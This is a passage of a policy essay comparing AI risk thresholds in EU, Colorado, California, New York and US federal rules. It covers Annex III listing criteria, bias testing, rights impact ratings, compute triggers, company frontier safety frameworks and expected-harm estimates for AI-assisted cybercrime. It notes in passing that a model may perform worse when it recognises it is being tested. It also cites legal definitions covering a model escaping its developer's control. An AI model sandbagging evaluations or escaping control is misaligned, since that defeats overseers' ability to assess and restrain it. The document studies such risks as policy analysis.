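Annex III appears to regulate mainly by individual stakes. A screener that one workshop uses on 40 applicants a year has the same status as one that a recruitment platform uses on four million. The Commission does, however, consider the number of people affected when it decides what belongs on the list.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, a copy of the provision that governs changes to Annex III, sets two conditions for adding a use. It must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least equal to that of the uses already there. In judging the risk, the Commission has to consider how widely people use the system or are likely to use it. It must also consider how intense the harm could be and whether it could "affect multiple persons" or fall disproportionately on one group.

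Several other criteria concern the position of the person affected, including whether she can opt out, how much less power she has than the organisation using the system, and how easily the result can be reversed. The Commission may not treat an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. It must also consider how likely a person is to be able to override the system. Human involvement is therefore relevant to deciding what the list contains, but not to deciding whether a given product is on it.

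If the Commission wanted to add software that chooses which pupils get extra tutoring to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, it would have to consider how many schools use the software, whether parents can refuse it, and how much a child loses by being passed over. Article 7 also requires it to consider the size and likelihood of benefits "for individuals, groups, or society at large". If the software directed scarce tutors to the children who would gain most, that benefit would count against listing it, even though some children would lose their places.

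Article 7 therefore lists expected loss to one person, total harm and total benefit as criteria, but gives them no weights. One official could add the tutoring software because the children it rejects lose a lot, another could leave it out because children on the whole do better, and both would have followed the article. The requirement that the risk match existing entries limits this discretion somewhat, but those entries range from targeted job advertisements to decisions about asylum, so almost any serious use will resemble one of them.

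The Commission must review the list every year. In a report of 22 May 2026, which Addleshaw Goddard describes, it decided that amendments would be premature while the classification guidelines were unfinished. It named some matters to watch, including therapy chatbots and addictive design. These could harm a person badly without making a formal decision about her, so a list of decisions does not easily cover them.

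### Duties without finished standards

The provider of a system classed as high-risk must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It must also check the data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions and monitor how it performs. If an exam board buys a marking system, the board is the deployer and the company that built the system is the provider.

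These duties include little detail on how accurate a system must be. The Act leaves most of that to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation.

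By then the EU had postponed the duties, which had been due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking compliance, which together had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

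The postponement is easier to justify for providers than for the people their systems judge. A company cannot easily show that the risk from its exam marker is acceptable when nobody has said how to test it. But a candidate whose script a machine marks badly in June 2027 will have none of the Act's high-risk protections, and her loss will be just as great as if the standards had been ready. For 16 months longer than planned, Europe will have elaborate rules for deciding which systems are high-risk but no enforceable limits on those systems. Some outright bans already apply. Since February 2025, employers and schools have been barred from using AI to read people's emotions, with narrow exceptions.

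### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 Act, SB 24-205, applied to AI systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, meaning one about education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or government services. Its main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, the central duties were to take care to reduce the risk of discrimination, carry out an annual impact assessment and maintain a risk-management programme.

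Industry objected that this was unworkable and would burden small companies most. Governor Jared Polis had worried about the law's complexity even when he signed it. In April 2026 the AI company x.AI sued to stop the state from enforcing the law, and the federal government moved to join the suit, its first such move against a state AI law. On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless x.AI persuades a court to block it.

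The new law still applies to consequential decisions but drops the term "high-risk" and the 2024 Act's duties to prevent discrimination. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" such a decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone decides. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. The state's attorney general may further define "materially influences".

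A CV screener that ranks applicants clearly meets this test, and so does a credit score that a lender relies on. Software that only summarises or organises information for a human reviewer falls outside the law. This exclusion is broader than the European one and carries the risk FRA describes, because a summary that omits an applicant's best job can lose her the interview, as a low rank can. The requirement to affect the outcome could also be hard to apply. Suppose a lender refuses a loan to someone with no income and a score of 410. The loan officer may have seen the score first, but would have refused without it. Whether the applicant is owed an explanation depends on whether the test applies to her own case or to how the lender normally decides.

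The law no longer imposes a duty of care or requires annual impact assessments, a risk-management programme or notice to the attorney general of certain risks. It keeps duties to inform people, and the attorney general is still the only enforcer. Before using the technology, a deployer must give notice, which can be a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it, describe the part the technology played and tell the person what rights they have.

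She may then see the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. She may also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant evidence and must not simply defer to the machine. But the law gives no right to have a score or prediction corrected. For example, an applicant can have a false record of a 2023 loan default corrected, but she cannot demand a new score by arguing that the model underestimates people like her.

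Colorado has thus moved from trying to limit the harm to giving people reasons and a hearing. The previous section's argument that people are owed reasons supports this duty however accurate the system is, so the new law protects something worthwhile. It does much less about a system that is systematically wrong. A woman who receives a clear explanation of why a screener rejected her cannot tell from it that the screener rejects women more often than men. She would need figures for all applicants, which the new law does not require employers to compile. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies to her case, and SB 26-189 divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, but someone has to discover the pattern first.

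### Measuring unequal results

A simple way to look for such a pattern is the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for judging hiring procedures. An investigator divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Investigators usually take a result below 0.8 as a sign that the procedure may be discriminatory and needs a closer look.

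Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs through a CV screener, which passes 120 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the ratio is

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75.

The screener fails because it selected 90 of the women, and to pass it needed to select at least 96, or 48%.

The test is easy to run, but the ratio alone does not show how strong the evidence is. With 20 men and 20 women, the same rates would mean 12 men and 9 women, and a gap of three people could easily be chance. With 200 of each, a gap this large would occur only about three times in a thousand if the screener treated men and women alike. A small employer may therefore fail the test by chance, and a very large one may pass despite a difference that is almost certainly real.

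The result also depends on which outcome the investigator counts. An exam marker that passes 95% of native speakers and 80% of other candidates would meet the test's standard, because the ratio of pass rates is 0.84. Yet the other candidates are four times as likely to fail (20% compared with 5%), and failing is the outcome that matters most to them. It would make more sense for a rule about individual stakes to compare the rates at which people lose something, at least where most people succeed.

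The test also does not measure accuracy. A lottery would pass it while ignoring applicants' ability, and a perfectly accurate screener could fail it if the two groups of applicants differed in relevant qualifications. This is one source of the political dispute over Colorado's first law. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami, President Trump's position is that state duties on algorithmic discrimination push developers into decisions based on race and sex. A developer could indeed raise a failing ratio by setting a lower cut-off for women, which would treat individual men and women differently. But it could also find that the screener penalises employment gaps that do not predict performance, and that removing this penalty raises the ratio to 0.85. The test does not show which remedy is appropriate, so it is best used to decide which systems to investigate.

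Even a rule that protects each person separately has to use statistics about groups. A single rejection doesn't show how likely that applicant was to be wrongly rejected, so an auditor has to estimate the chance from what happened to many similar people, and has to choose which similarities matter.

### Rating each right separately

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act also provides for broader evidence by requiring some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A state school that uses AI to mark exams and a bank that uses it to score credit would both have to do an assessment. An ordinary private employer that uses it to screen CVs would not, although the applicants may have as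 much to lose.

The Act does not prescribe a way to measure the effects. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes one that rates each right separately. For each right, the assessor estimates the likelihood of harm, which combines its probability with people's exposure to it, and the severity, which combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. Likelihood and severity each get one of four labels, from low to very high, and a four-by-four grid combines them into an overall rating for that right.

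Suppose a bank's tests show that its credit scorer often underestimates the ability of recent immigrants to repay. For the right to non-discrimination, the probability of harm is high and so is the exposure, because the error affects a large share of immigrant applicants. The harm is grave if it stops a family from buying a home, and hard to overcome if other banks buy the same scores. The assessor might rate the risk to this right as very high. The bank stores its data securely and explains its prices clearly, so the risks to data protection and consumer protection are rated low.

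Numbering these labels from 1 to 4 would give an average of (4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2, or medium. Adding three more rights that the system hardly affects would lower the average to 1.5. Mantelero does not allow this averaging. The rating for non-discrimination remains very high until the bank does something about discrimination, however well it protects everyone's data. The labels are also unsuitable for averaging because the step from low to medium may not be the same size as the step from high to very high.

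This is close to the contractualist idea that one person's serious complaint does not become weaker because others have no complaint. The method also resembles a limit on individual risk because Mantelero measures exposure as a share of the group that the system could affect. If a scorer wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, it gets the same rating at a local bank with 1,000 applicants, where it harms 10 people, as at a national bank with 10 million, where it harms 100,000. That share is a fair estimate of each applicant's risk, but a regulator would need other information to work out the total harm.

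Exposure depends heavily on the choice of group. In the earlier example of an exam marker whose 1,000 errors all fell on 5,000 second-language candidates, exposure is 1% across everyone who sat the exam but 20% among the second-language candidates. An assessor who overlooks this smaller group will give the system a reassuring rating.

Rights can still conflict when the ratings are not averaged. To find out whether a scorer discriminates against an ethnic minority, a bank may need to know which applicants belong to it, and collecting that information puts their privacy at greater risk. The 2026 regulation that delayed the high-risk duties lets deployers, as providers already could, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. In effect, the legislators decided that some loss of privacy was worth accepting for the sake of equal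 treatment. Mantelero's ratings would make that trade visible, but legislators would still have to judge whether to accept it.

The method has had some influence. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a note that Mantelero wrote for the Commission's research department to help applicants for EU research funding assess AI projects. The note uses the same four levels and produces no overall score, but it is not official guidance on the Act.

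### What companies and public bodies do now

FRA's report is the best available evidence on how people who build and use these systems think about individual harm. Its researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between the summer of 2024 and early 2025. They asked about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. There were 38 interviews, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. They also held a few focus groups and interviews with people such systems might affect.

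None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some checked for bias. They tended to overlook rights that no compliance department was responsible for. Providers of software that assesses how well children read, for example, often failed to consider how a wrong assessment might affect a child's right to education. The child could spend a year in the wrong reading group even if the software protected privacy and treated boys and girls equally.

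Interviewees also disagreed about classification. The researchers had picked systems that looked high-risk on an initial reading of the Act, but some of the people responsible for them thought that the exemption applied or were unsure. In some cases, people classified the same system differently. FRA suggests that this may be because some knew more than others about the system and the law. This is worrying because providers classify their own systems, so their duties may depend on whom the company asked.

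Thirty-eight interviews, some of them with outside experts, cannot show what proportion of European companies neglect fundamental rights. The interviews also took place before the duties applied and before the Commission published its draft guidelines, so some of the confusion may have cleared up since. Still, none of the organisations had a structured method, and those that agree to discuss fundamental rights with an EU agency are probably not the most careless. Several expected the Act to help them build better products and to stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

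FRA found that organisations used a patchwork of unproven measures to reduce the risks they identified. Many relied mainly on human oversight. FRA recommends that governments fund studies and tests of AI systems in high-risk areas, and that independent authorities with enough staff and expertise check companies' self-assessments.

Deployers will at least have a common form. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on 16 November 2026, invited comments until 15 January 2027, and asked for organisations willing to try it on their own systems. From 2 December 2027, deployers under Article 27 will have to send their assessment results to the national authority that supervises the market. The article does not set a rating at which they must give up the system, and they do not need the authority's approval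 before they switch it on.

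## Setting thresholds by the size of a possible catastrophe

A list of sensitive decisions does little to prevent catastrophes, because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will not announce that purpose, and the developer will not have intended it. Laws on catastrophic harm therefore put duties on the company that trains a very capable model, however its customers use it. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws. They identify these models by the computing power used to train them, and they mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much.

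### Which models the laws cover

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if they pose "systemic risk". The Act ties this phrase to the most capable models, though other fields use it more broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (online text as of July 2026), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

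The European Commission's *Recital 111*, the part of the preamble explaining this rule, defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises with each new generation of models, so the recital calls for adjusting the computation threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It also counts computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by moving work out of the main training run.

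Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model by its own decision. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, most of the criteria describe the model: its size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its test results, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The other two criteria, the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market, concern reach. The Act presumes that the market impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

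Suppose a company trains a modest model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, and 12,000 European firms build it into their customer service. Because the model has at least 10,000 business users, the Commission must presume that its market impact is high, but must still weigh this against its weak capabilities before deciding whether it is systemic. The model could not help anyone build a weapon, so if the Commission designates it, the reason will be the number of people a fault could reach. The EU's trigger therefore depends partly on aggregate harm.

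California set a narrower trigger in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. All of them must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of it. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that the law applies to about five to eight companies.

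SB 53 keeps the computing power test from SB 1047, despite Newsom's objections to that bill. It replaces the cost of the model with the revenue of the company, which is an even worse measure of danger. A firm with revenue of $400 million could train the most dangerous model in the world without having to produce a plan. The revenue test does spare small firms some paperwork. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

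New York now has nearly the same rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The earlier version covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing, but the final one covers the same models as California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The main difference is that a new office in New York's financial regulator can make further rules, so developers' duties there may grow without another vote (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

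### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

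Legislators seem to have negotiated these numbers rather than calculated them. SB 1047 had used $500 million for cyberattacks. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the same figure for New York's law before its amendment. Both states later halved the number of people but kept the $1 billion threshold. If we treat the two thresholds as equivalent, the change raised the property value equated with one casualty from $10 million to $20 million. The definition also counts a serious injury the same as a death.

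The words "single incident" make this an exceedance measure, so the yearly total does not matter. If a model helped criminals steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate frauds, the loss would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. The definition also sets no probability, though an engineer would expect such a measure to include one. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

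Its clause on cyberattacks applies only where nobody meaningfully oversees the model's conduct, so it covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own initiative but not one that helps a human hacker do the same damage. For weapons, by contrast, helping a person is enough for the rule to apply.

The definition handles the choice of baseline better. Developers may disregard information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A company therefore cannot excuse dangerous output by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot already provides it. This prevents one way the baseline could shift with each release.

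### Computing power as a first filter

Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk because compute only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts risk. Risk estimates based on compute can therefore be too high or too low, and these errors tend to get worse with time.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the systemic-risk duties, assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, or let providers contest the presumption quickly.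 The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

More efficient algorithms cause the opposite mistake. Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Next year, training an equally dangerous model would take about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. In three years it would take about 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's as well.

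The usual defence of compute thresholds is that compute should only be a first filter, followed by better tests. Koessler and colleagues make this argument, as do Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in separate work. It is a good answer to the complaint about harmless models, since a false alarm means some testing and paperwork for a large company, but much weaker on dangerous models that slip through, because nobody applies the better tests to them.

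The defence therefore depends on whether regulators have another way to reach such a model. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25, but California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, on whether the definitions still fit frontier models, but changing them takes a new law. California's threshold is also ten times as high, so more models fall below it.

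### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

After a filter has selected a model, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. A capability threshold, in Koessler and colleagues' terms, is something the model can do, such as giving a beginner useful help with a known biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, it might require that the model raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 50 people by no more than 1 in 100,000. The same capability can carry very different risks, depending on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared.

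Risk thresholds are closer to what matters. They also let a regulator treat cyberattacks and pandemics consistently by counting deaths or dollars for both. And if a company has to name its limit in advance, it can't see an alarming estimate and then decide it is acceptable. But the estimates are unreliable, and a company whose release depends on a low estimate has a reason to produce one.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first and using it to work out a capability threshold, which companies can then test. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $100 million a year of extra expected damage from a model. Analysts expect criminals to misuse it 1,000 times a year and to do $1 million of damage whenever they succeed. If P is the chance of success,

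1,000 × P × $1 million ≤ $100 million, so P ≤ 0.1.

The company should add safeguards once the model succeeds in more than 10% of realistic tests. If it sells only to vetted customers and the expected number of attempts falls to 200, the limit rises to 50%. The company can measure the model's success rate before release, but it must guess the number of attempts. If the true number is 5,000, a model with a 10% success rate will do five times the damage the regulator meant to allow. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

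### Developers choose the limit

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set their thresholds and what they do when a model reaches them. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no limit of its own on releasing a model. The figure of 50 people only determines which risks the framework must discuss.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a limit. It is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. A signatory identifies the systemic risks from its model, estimates the probability and severity of each, and compares them with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand. For the main risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests understated what the model can do, users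 later find ways to make it more capable, or safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable but requires it to define that level in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this requirement crucial because it prevents companies from loosening the limit when a release is due. But companies may estimate risk in words alone. One company may call a risk "moderate" and release its model, while another calls the same risk "critical" and holds its model back, even if both follow their own criteria.

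The main protection against a lax choice is that the company must justify it to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. The company must also divide responsibility for risks internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles, which separate the people who own a risk from those who check how it is managed. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information or order recalls, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will judge these reports.

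Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper published in July, compared the frameworks of the three leading American developers. In summary, these are the levels at which each company requires more safeguards:

| Framework | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | No threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher level for help to expert teams with weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Progress at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation |
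| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, for people with low to medium resources | Progress substantially faster than in the past |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automated operations against reasonably well-defended targets; a higher level for the best-defended ones | Meaningful help to novices with known threats; a higher level for dangerous new ones | A new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

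Google DeepMind defines its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by risk, without giving a number, while the other two companies mostly describe capabilities. These differences have practical effects. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were both tested on a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No earlier model in the comparison had completed it. OpenAI classed its model as high-risk and introduced safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing under it despite performing better on the test.

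Written thresholds can also become less effective when a model reaches them. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, another model from April, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already give "significant help" of the kind described in its higher weapons threshold, if the wording is read literally. The company thought the literal reading was a poor match for the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording. It may be right about the danger, but the Code's main safeguard is that companies commit themselves beforehand, and a commitment offers little protection if they can reinterpret it afterwards.

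### Putting a number on cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders could check. For each kind of misuse j, they calculate expected yearly harm as

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j,

where N_j is the number of attempts a year, P_j the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h_j the average harm when it does. This resembles the formula for aggregate harm, except that N_j counts attacks and not people exposed. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They then multiply by a factor s for the way the developer releases the model. It is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's online service, 2 if anyone can download it, and much less if only vetted customers have access.

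Their starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of crime. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of those succeed, as in the network test:

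5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

Across all ten kinds of crime, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public. Restricting access changes the result enormously:

| Who can use the model | Extra harm a year | Range for a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
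| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and concludes that public access is clearly above it. Vetted access would stay within the threshold only if audits showed that it cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9).

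The ranges understate the uncertainty because they reflect only uncertainty in the baseline. The authors guessed the release factors and the numbers of extra attacks, and they present the whole calculation as an illustration. The 60% chance of success taken from the network test is especially doubtful, because multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack on a large company gives 8.4%. The authors don't resolve this discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the contribution from such attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

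They also leave out everything AI does for defenders, replying that even if defensive AI cancelled all the extra low-skill crime, $18.25 billion would remain. But that figure assumes a 60% success rate. At 8.4%, less than $3 billion would remain, and with the lowest baseline as well, about $0.55 billion. The doubtful inputs are unlikely to all err in the same direction, so the harm from public access probably does exceed $1 billion, but this is less certain than the table suggests. Some other omissions make the estimate too low. For example, the calculation counts only additional attacks. If 60% of the 50,000 existing attempts on large companies also succeeded, that alone would add $20 billion.

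A more basic difficulty is that the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to one incident, while the estimate is a yearly total. The paper acknowledges this and uses the figure only as a rough reference. Nearly three-quarters of its total comes from common crimes such as stealing passwords by email, where it assumes 1.92 million additional successes at $10,000 each. Someone who adds up harm should want to limit these losses, but a rule against catastrophes would ignore them because they are not catastrophes. The estimate is therefore an argument for a limit on total harm, even though it takes its $1 billion figure from a law about single incidents.

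This also explains why the same method still gives $49.9 billion, far above the reference, for a model that never completes the network test. Yet the paper proposes requiring extra safeguards once a model first completes the test. It justifies this by the change in capability and says the proposal would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That is reasonable, but it means that the expected-harm calculation does not determine the threshold.

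The proposed rule also has a statistical flaw. It applies only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, which is meant to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the kind of interval specified, one success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Whether the rule applies therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The proposal does require fixing the number of attempts beforehand, along with the computation each attempt may use, because models do better when they can work for longer. A trigger based only on training compute does not account for that improvement.

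### Why biological risk has no number

Anterola and colleagues decline to give an estimate for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can use data to catch a wrong assumption, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, their chance of success and the resulting deaths are all hypothetical.

Tests of AI models do not fill the gap, because they mostly measure knowledge. An attacker would have to succeed at several stages, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of finding the right information and a 1% chance of managing the practical work, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that supplies the information with certainty raises this only to 1%. If AI also raised the chance of managing the practical work to 10%, the overall chance would be 10%, twenty times the original.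 The paper's assessment is that the practical barriers still hold but are weakening as laboratory work becomes more automated.

The few studies of the whole process are inconclusive. A 2024 RAND experiment found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without the language models of the time. In Anthropic's own trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested. The authors want biosecurity specialists to estimate how much AI helps at each stage before anyone sets a threshold.

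Companies have acted without waiting for a number. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower weapons threshold, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that it had. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5. This is sensible when the possible harm is so large and the safeguards are affordable, but it leaves a gap for disasters smaller than a pandemic. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53, but the companies' thresholds are mostly set for much larger disasters.

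AI that speeds up AI research is even harder to link to a number of deaths, so the paper uses the speed of progress instead. Its proposed threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. This matches Anthropic's standard of double speed for a year, since both give one extra year of progress: (5 − 1) × ¼ = (2 − 1) × 1. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's models improved on an index of test scores at a rate of 43.6 points a year, which was 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and below the proposed threshold.

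However, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold because of what it expected from future models. A threshold based only on finished models tends to be met later than one that includes expectations. The paper also chose the fivefold figure because it was the least demanding standard that all three companies had implicitly accepted. That makes agreement easier, but it doesn't require any of them to be more careful than it had already promised to be.

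### Case-by-case control in the United States

The federal government also once used a compute trigger. A 2023 executive order required developers to notify it about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration now uses a looser arrangement, described in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A June 2026 order asked for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licence requirement.

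On 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. A developer that expects such treatment is unlikely to see the examination as voluntary.

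Acting case by case lets officials respond to what a particular model does, without waiting for it to exceed a threshold that legislators set years earlier. But a developer cannot find out in advance which models the government will stop or what evidence would change its decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether it treats companies alike. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

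Three proposals in Congress would give federal control of AI a basis in statute, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place. They differ mainly in who has to act before a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval first. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the government's power to block a model would matter more than any rule known in advance.

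The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow, which could be based on a measure of speed like the one Anterola and colleagues propose. Most of the provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, so if the law passed in January 2027, most of these controls would not apply until the middle of 2028.

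## Checking for harms that neither kind of threshold catches

A regulator could adopt rules about important decisions and rules about catastrophes and still miss serious harm, because each rule applies to one thing at a time, such as one company's system or one accident. Some harms show up only when many systems or accidents are considered together. To search for gaps, a regulator can identify what each rule examines and then look for harms across a wider group.

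| What the rule examines | What to check as well | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One employer's system | How many people every employer rejects | Ten employers that use the same CV screener |
| The loss to one user | The size of the effect across all users, measured in ordinary use | A chatbot that quietly argues for a policy |
| The purpose the provider declares | What customers really do with the system | A general-purpose assistant that ranks job applicants |
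| One incident | Whether incidents share a cause, and whether their rate is rising | Thousands of minor injuries from one faulty update |
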